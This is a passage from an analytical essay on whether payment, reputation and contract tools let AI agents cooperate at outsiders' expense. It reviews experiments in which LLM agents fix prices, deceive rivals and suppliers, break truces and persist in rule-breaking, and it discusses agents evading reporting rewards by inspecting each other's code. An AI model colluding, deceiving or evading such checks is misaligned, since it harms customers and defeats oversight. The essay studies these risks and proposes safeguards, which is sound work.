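Early x402 data give little support to the prediction about users refused by other payment services. Hodge found that much of the trade in late 2025 was speculation, consistent with people creating joke cryptocurrencies, and that there was also a burst of payments to one AI service. Nothing suggests that other payment services had turned these buyers away. However, x402 payments are mostly tiny, averaging about 30 cents, so a launderer would have little use for the system.

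The evidence on moving reputations between platforms is also unfavourable so far. Xiong and colleagues found no significant link between the scores of the same agents on different blockchains, though this may only mean that most of the scores are meaningless. A better test would follow agents with real customers after a large platform closed.

Control over payments is already concentrated, even without much escrow. Ling and colleagues found that one facilitator handled 64% of x402 payments on the Base blockchain and one handled 68% on Solana. A facilitator can't steal the money as Evolution's operators did, but it can refuse to pass on a payment. Circle may have even more control. It issues USDC, a cryptocurrency worth about a dollar, and can freeze the coins in a wallet. Hodge found that 99.6% of x402's value moved in USDC.

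### Where agents differ from offenders

Gambetta's criminals have to worry that anyone willing to join a crime may also cheat his partners. Two copies of the same agent with the same instructions have less reason to worry, because each can predict the other by considering what it would do itself. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* argues that agents with similar rules for cooperating will recognize each other and cooperate. If so, copies could collude without a registry or escrow, and restricting these tools would do little to stop them. The tools would matter mainly for deals between different kinds of agents.

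Cheap identities, by contrast, weaken all reputations. Starting again on Agora cost Evolution's sellers thousands of dollars, but the owner of a disgraced agent can register another and buy it good reviews for a few cents. The owner can also buy an established agent, because the reviews stay with the agent's number when it changes owners. As long as this is so easy, reputation can support only very small deals, whether harmful or not.

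Agents don't fear violence or prison. The Mexican Mafia can tax street dealers because the dealers expect to end up in jail, and corrupt officials can hold evidence over each other because a conviction would ruin them. Such threats can still work on an agent's owner, if anyone knows who the owner is. Hodge notes that owners don't have to declare themselves and mostly don't. Trust between anonymous agents therefore has to rest mainly on money, such as deposits and collateral. This could spare outsiders some harm, because a smart contract doesn't spread distrust to keep its customers, as a mafioso might, and nobody has to commit murder to join.

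Finally, agents can leave far more complete records than people do. Offenders often avoid trust devices that could serve as evidence against them, so fewer of them might use agents that keep full logs. But although each x402 payment is public, the ledger omits the most important facts, which are what the buyer received and who controls the wallets. Hodge adds that controls designed for people's payments work badly for agents' payments, because each one is too small to attract attention and there are too many to review by hand.

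### Proposed safeguards

Most of Xiong and colleagues' recommendations would make reviews more reliable, such as using the median score instead of the average, limiting how much any one reviewer counts, and requiring proof of payment. These changes would protect buyers from dishonest sellers in harmless deals, but also in harmful ones, such as when a gang is looking for a trustworthy money launderer.

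A registry could protect outsiders by letting them leave ratings too. ERC-8004 already allows this, since anyone except an agent's owner or operator can score it. Requiring proof of payment would shut out fake reviewers, but it would also shut out fraud victims and neighbours, who never bought anything from the agent. A registry could instead keep a separate channel for complaints and ask for evidence of harm. It would also need some defence against blackmailers who threaten to post false complaints.

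Customers might not care about complaints from outsiders an agent has harmed. Someone hiring an agent to send fraudulent messages could even take the complaints as proof that it works. Complaints would help only if someone with the power to exclude the agent acted on them, and outsiders who don't notice their losses would never complain.

A second proposal is to give operators a duty to refuse service to harmful users. One precedent is the fine on AC-Treuhand, which European judges upheld even though the consultancy sold no stabilisers itself. Such a duty could take effect quickly, because one facilitator handles about two-thirds of payments on each of the main blockchains. But a facilitator sees only a payment of a few cents, not what it is for, so it would have to rely on complaints or lists of banned wallets. Banned users could also move elsewhere, as Huione's vendors moved to Tudou.

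Some smart contracts have no operator who could refuse service. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a US appeals court ruled that the Treasury couldn't sanction the unchangeable smart contracts of Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from, because nobody owned them. A duty to refuse service would therefore apply to companies such as facilitators, but it could push harmful trade towards software that nobody controls.

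A duty to refuse also gives operators power over lawful users. They could abuse it, as the Diamond Dealers Club did when it expelled Martin Rapaport. An agent's owner would need a right of appeal, preferably to someone who doesn't compete with the owner.

The third proposal is to reward those who report harmful deals, as leniency programmes do for cartel members. But two copies of the same program would probably both report or both stay silent, so neither would have reason to try to report first. Agents that can read each other's code could also refuse to collude with any program that contains an instruction to report.

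Rewards would therefore have to go to people whose decisions the programs can't inspect, such as an agent's owner or the engineer who maintains it. These people can lose money or go to prison, and they may have full logs to hand over. The size of the reward also matters because leniency can sometimes make a corrupt deal easier to enforce. Where identities are easy to create, someone could set up both sides of a fake conspiracy and collect a reward for exposing it, so an authority should pay only when it can identify real victims.

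## Experiments with AI agents that cooperate at others' expense

AI agents still do too little real trade with each other to show whether trust tools harm outsiders, so the evidence has to come from experiments. Most of these study collusion, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. The definition doesn't require intent or a broken law, because it may make no sense to say a simple trading program intends anything, and existing laws may not cover what it does.

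Unlike explicit collusion, tacit collusion involves no communication between the parties. It fits poorly with the general claim that trust infrastructure enables harmful cooperation, because it harms customers without ratings, escrow or contracts.

### Sellers that can't talk

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed that tacit collusion can arise between programs far simpler than a language model. Their programs used Q-learning, a method of trying out actions and gradually favouring those that earn most. Two competing programs learned to charge more than the competitive price. If one cut its price, the other cut its own in response, then gradually raised it again over several periods, much as a cartel might punish a member that cheats. But the programs needed long and costly training, and competitors could easily exploit them, so it was unclear whether real firms would use them.

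Language models don't need this training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents in the same simulated market for 300 periods. Each agent received both sellers' recent prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. The agents couldn't message each other, and neither was told that its competitor was a computer program.

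The market works as if 100 customers each bought one unit from either seller or nothing at all. If a unit costs $1 to make, the demand formula gives these results per period:

| Price charged by both sellers | Sellers' combined profit | Customers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.47 (competitive) | $44.6 | $71.5 | $116.1 |
| $1.92 (monopoly) | $67.5 | $32.7 | $100.2 |

Raising the price from the competitive level to the monopoly level earns the sellers about $23 more and costs their customers about $39, so a successful cartel in this market is harmful cooperation. Each seller also has the usual incentive to cheat, because if one charges $1.92, the other can earn about $7 more that period by charging $1.66.

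Fish and colleagues told every agent to maximize long-run profit and said nothing about colluding or avoiding price wars. One version of the prompt also warned against anything that would undermine profitability. The other encouraged risky experiments and noted that a seller who undercuts the competition usually sells more. Both versions, run 21 times each, led to prices above the competitive level. The version that stressed profitability led to much higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to profits close to a monopoly's. An owner could therefore raise prices by adding a sentence to the prompt that sounds like ordinary business advice.

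The agents' notes suggested that they were partly trying to avoid price wars. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned price wars, so Fish and colleagues tested the idea directly. They rewound the runs to an earlier period and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agents then charged substantially more. Agents using GPT-5.2, a much newer model, also charged more than the competitive price, and the researchers found similar behaviour in auctions.

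Not every model behaves this way. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) used the same market to compare models from four companies. Sellers using Claude or Gemini captured 72–79% of the extra profit available to a monopoly, those using DeepSeek captured 24%, and those using GPT captured none. The GPT result is hard to reconcile with the GPT-5.2 result, and small differences in the set-up may affect the outcome as much as the choice of model.

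*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that collusion among AI sellers weakened when some were more patient or had better data than others, but not when they ran on models of different sizes.

High prices alone don't prove that agents are colluding. As *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out, the agents may have misread their market, for example by underestimating how many customers a price cut would attract. In an enforced cartel, other sellers would respond to a price cut with cuts of their own, making cheating unprofitable. Fish and colleagues found that agents answered low prices with low prices for several periods, which is consistent with punishment but also with sellers just following each other. Distinguishing misjudgement from enforcement matters because better data might correct a misjudgement but would only help a real cartel catch cheats.

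### Letting sellers talk

Messages are the simplest trust device researchers have added to these markets. Sellers can use them to state the terms of an agreement, although nothing forces anyone to keep it. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) compared double auctions with and without messages between sellers, with agents that used GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a double auction, sellers name the prices they want, buyers name the prices they will pay, and compatible offers lead to a sale.

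Sellers who could send messages tried to coordinate much more often and asked for more than the competitive price. Without messages, asking prices were no longer above the competitive level after the first 10 of 30 rounds. But the sellers who could send messages earned less in total, probably because their high asking prices lost them sales, though they did better towards the end. Buyers may still have lost out, because a missed sale can hurt the buyer as well as the seller.

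In another set of auctions, *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents* reports that every model tested used an optional chat channel to agree on price floors, although their instructions did not suggest doing so.

### Cartels among vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, runs a longer and less scripted simulation called Vending-Bench Arena. Typically, four agents run competing vending machines at one location for a simulated year. Each starts with $500, finds its own suppliers and sets its own prices. The agents can email each other and transfer money or goods, but nobody enforces their agreements. Their instructions are to make a profit and include no advice for or against misconduct.

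Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, analysed 2,583 emails from 20 of these simulations, written by agents based on 13 models. They used another model to look for lies, manipulation, threats and proposals to collude, and checked factual claims against the simulation's records. They found at least one of these behaviours in 12.6% of the emails, which they classified as misaligned. About a fifth of those, roughly 70 emails, involved collusion. In one, an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that a rival charge $2.50 for standard snacks and $3 for water.

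These figures count proposals whether or not anyone accepted them. They exclude agreements to pool orders so that everyone can meet a supplier's minimum, which don't necessarily hurt customers. Open refusals to collude were rare. Li and colleagues put them in a category of pro-competitive emails that made up at most about 1% of the total, though an agent could also avoid colluding by ignoring a proposal or changing the subject.

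The agents often broke their promises to transfer money or goods. They kept 57% of those made in misaligned emails and 32% of those made in neutral emails. Most misaligned emails contained false claims rather than plans to collude, so the higher rate doesn't show that cartel members were unusually reliable. Both rates were low enough that deposits or binding contracts could have raised them substantially.

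Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) describes tests of 20 models by Soltes and Jung of Harvard, working with Andon Labs. Some of the cartels that AI agents formed collapsed much as price-fixing agreements among lysine producers had. In one simulation, three agents formed the "Bay Street Triumvirate", which fell apart when one found another undercutting the agreed prices.

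In the summer of 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to sell drinks for no less than $2.15, then charged $2.14 (TechCrunch, quoted in Reece, 2026). Each bottle cost the sellers $1.50. If three sellers each sold 100 bottles at the agreed price, each would earn $65, but one that took all 300 sales at $2.14 would earn $192. Customers would save one cent a bottle. A broken agreement helps outsiders much more if it starts a price war.

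The other two competitors in that test were Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. Opus 5 also noted at one point that price-fixing could break American competition law, but it later moved towards similar arrangements, including a proposal to divide up products.

Newer models have not steadily become more or less likely to collude. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less often than earlier models. In the company's other business simulations, Claude Fable 5 then formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 for Opus 4.8 (Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*). By September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported no collusion by any of those three models.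 This is weak evidence that the models are more ethical, because they competed in only four games and all three deceived suppliers. Still, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol are direct successors of models that had agreed on prices a few months earlier.

### Bans, fines and memory

One remedy is to tell agents not to collude. *Institutional AI* (2026) compared this with enforcement in a simulated market where firms choose how much to produce and the price depends on their total output. It tested six model configurations, with 90 runs under each set of rules.

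| Rules | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| A ban written into the prompt | 44.4% |
| Public rules with enforced penalties | 5.6% |

The ban alone prevented severe collusion in only about five of the 90 runs, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more under the ban. Enforced penalties prevented severe collusion in about 40. Cartels use monitoring and penalties to keep members loyal, but here the same tools protected customers because the enforcer was not working for the sellers.

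A penalty may work less well on agents that are already used to breaking a rule together. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied pairs of agents that had learned to do this because it was rewarded. After he told them the reward had stopped, pairs using three recent models still broke the rule in 56%, 97% and 100% of later rounds. Erasing both agents' memories stopped the rule-breaking every time. When he erased only one agent's memory and gave no reward, that agent followed the rule, but its partner often kept breaking it.

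A shared history can therefore sustain joint misconduct without a registry or escrow. However, the agents in this task were checking each other's work, not setting prices. Cahyono also tried a pricing game and an auction with GPT-6-Luna, but neither was a usable test because agents without any history didn't reliably compete.

### Contracts without outsiders, and outsiders without contracts

The experiments that come closest to testing trust devices leave out the people who might be harmed. *CoopEval* (2026) placed agents based on six models in four standard games in which players do better together by cooperating but each is tempted not to. It compared four devices: repeated play, reputation, contracts, and a mediator that could choose on the players' behalf. Without any device, all the models acted selfishly. Contracts and mediation worked best, according to a summary of the results in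 *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026).

This is good evidence that binding devices make agents cooperate. But only the players gain or lose in these games, so more cooperation always looks like an improvement. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) goes further by letting agents negotiate their own contracts, in forms from everyday language to computer code. It also looks at what the parties gain.

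Reputation gives less consistent results. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), agents sold services whose value customers couldn't judge, such as a car repair that may be unnecessary. Sellers without an explicit concern for others tended to cheat, and reputation had mixed effects on their honesty. A rating system that doesn't make sellers honest will also do little to help criminals trust each other.

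Other researchers have measured what outsiders lose, but without varying a trust device. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulated a market in which a shopping platform ranks products, and sellers can manipulate how their products appear. Buyers are outsiders to any cooperation the platform and sellers learn.

| Who learns from experience | Change in buyers' gains |
|---|---|
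| Sellers only | +9.6% |
| Platform only | −27.0% |
| Both | −37.1% |

Added together, the separate effects would cut buyers' gains by about 17%. The remaining loss of about 20 percentage points arose only when the platform and the sellers both learned, though they had signed no agreement.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) proposes an experiment that would combine some of these elements. It would compare announcements that sellers can make for free with a promise backed by a bond. The paper's theory predicts that agents will ignore the announcements and respond to the bond. The experiment would also measure collusion between sellers, but it is mainly about whether sellers cheat their own customers.

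### The missing experiment

Testing the general claim requires randomly assigning which agents get a binding device, then measuring both the useful and the harmful deals that follow. None of these studies does this, though researchers could with existing tools.

Fish and colleagues' market would be a good starting point, because its demand formula shows exactly what customers lose at each price. The sellers would also need a harmless reason to cooperate, such as pooling their orders to get a discount from a supplier. Each group of sellers would then receive one of these sets of tools at random:

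| Tools | What the sellers can do |
|---|---|
| None | See each other's prices |
| Messages | Also discuss prices and joint orders |
| Messages and ratings | Also rate partners on whether they kept their word |
| Messages and deposits | Also lock up money that a cheat forfeits |
| Messages and contracts | Also let software carry out whatever they have agreed |

The groups with ratings, deposits or contracts should be compared with the group that has only messages. Otherwise, the effect of talking would be counted as an effect of those devices. Partners would have to change during the experiment, because ratings would tell sellers little about partners they already knew. Undercutting a cartel at the monopoly price gains a seller only about $7, so a deposit of $8 a period would be enough to protect the cartel if a cheat always lost it.

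The researchers would count the cartels and joint orders under each set of tools, and add up the gains and losses of sellers and customers. A full cartel in this market does about $16 of net harm per period. If a joint order saved the sellers $4 and left prices unchanged, a tool would have to produce about four extra joint orders to offset the harm from each extra cartel. The claim that trust infrastructure enables harmful cooperation would be weakened if contracts increased joint orders but not prices. It would also be weakened if prices were equally high in every group, because the tools would have made no difference to customers.

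The result would also depend on what share of the market's opportunities the researchers made harmless, so they should vary that share, along with the models and prompts, instead of reporting a single total.

### Simulated and real markets

Simulations can show that a model is capable of colluding, but they don't reliably predict how often it will. Most include only a few sellers and don't let new ones enter when prices are high. Real firms can also replace an agent that loses money, and they may worry about lawsuits. But real sellers may use the same model for years, which gives its behavior more time to affect customers.

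Success in a simulation doesn't guarantee success in business. GPT-6 Astra made an average of $15,515 running a vending machine alone for a simulated year in a test by Andon Labs. The company later gave three newer models $1,000 for each of 15 real businesses, and all 15 lost money over 77 hours (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). GPT-6.2 Astra did best, losing an average of $89 per business, but it sold nothing. Three days is far too short to judge a business, and the test didn't examine collusion, but the models clearly had more trouble finding real customers than serving simulated ones.

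Data from real markets come mostly from older pricing software. Many German petrol stations began using adaptive pricing programs in 2017. Hammond and colleagues, citing a 2020 study by Assad and colleagues, report that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two stations and by 9% across all markets with competition. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports an increase of about 36% for markets with two or three stations. These percentages apply to the stations' margins, not the price of petrol, so if a station had been making 10 cents a litre, a 28% increase would cost drivers another 2.8 cents a litre.

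The effect was larger where only two stations competed, as one would expect if the stations were tacitly colluding, since each has only one rival to watch. But stations choose when to adopt software, and those that adopted it may also have been changing their business in other ways.

Newer pricing systems are also spreading. Fish and colleagues cite research showing that the share of pricing jobs involving AI has grown more than tenfold since 2010, and that firms that adopted AI pricing raised their markups faster. They also note that Delta and Virgin Atlantic have begun using generative AI in pricing. As with the landlords who used rent-setting software, the faster growth in markups could reflect collusion or better predictions of what each customer will pay.

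The petrol stations' programs had no explicit way to communicate or sign a contract. Their behavior is therefore evidence that automated sellers can cost customers money without any new trust device, but it doesn't show how much more customers would pay if the programs could make binding agreements.
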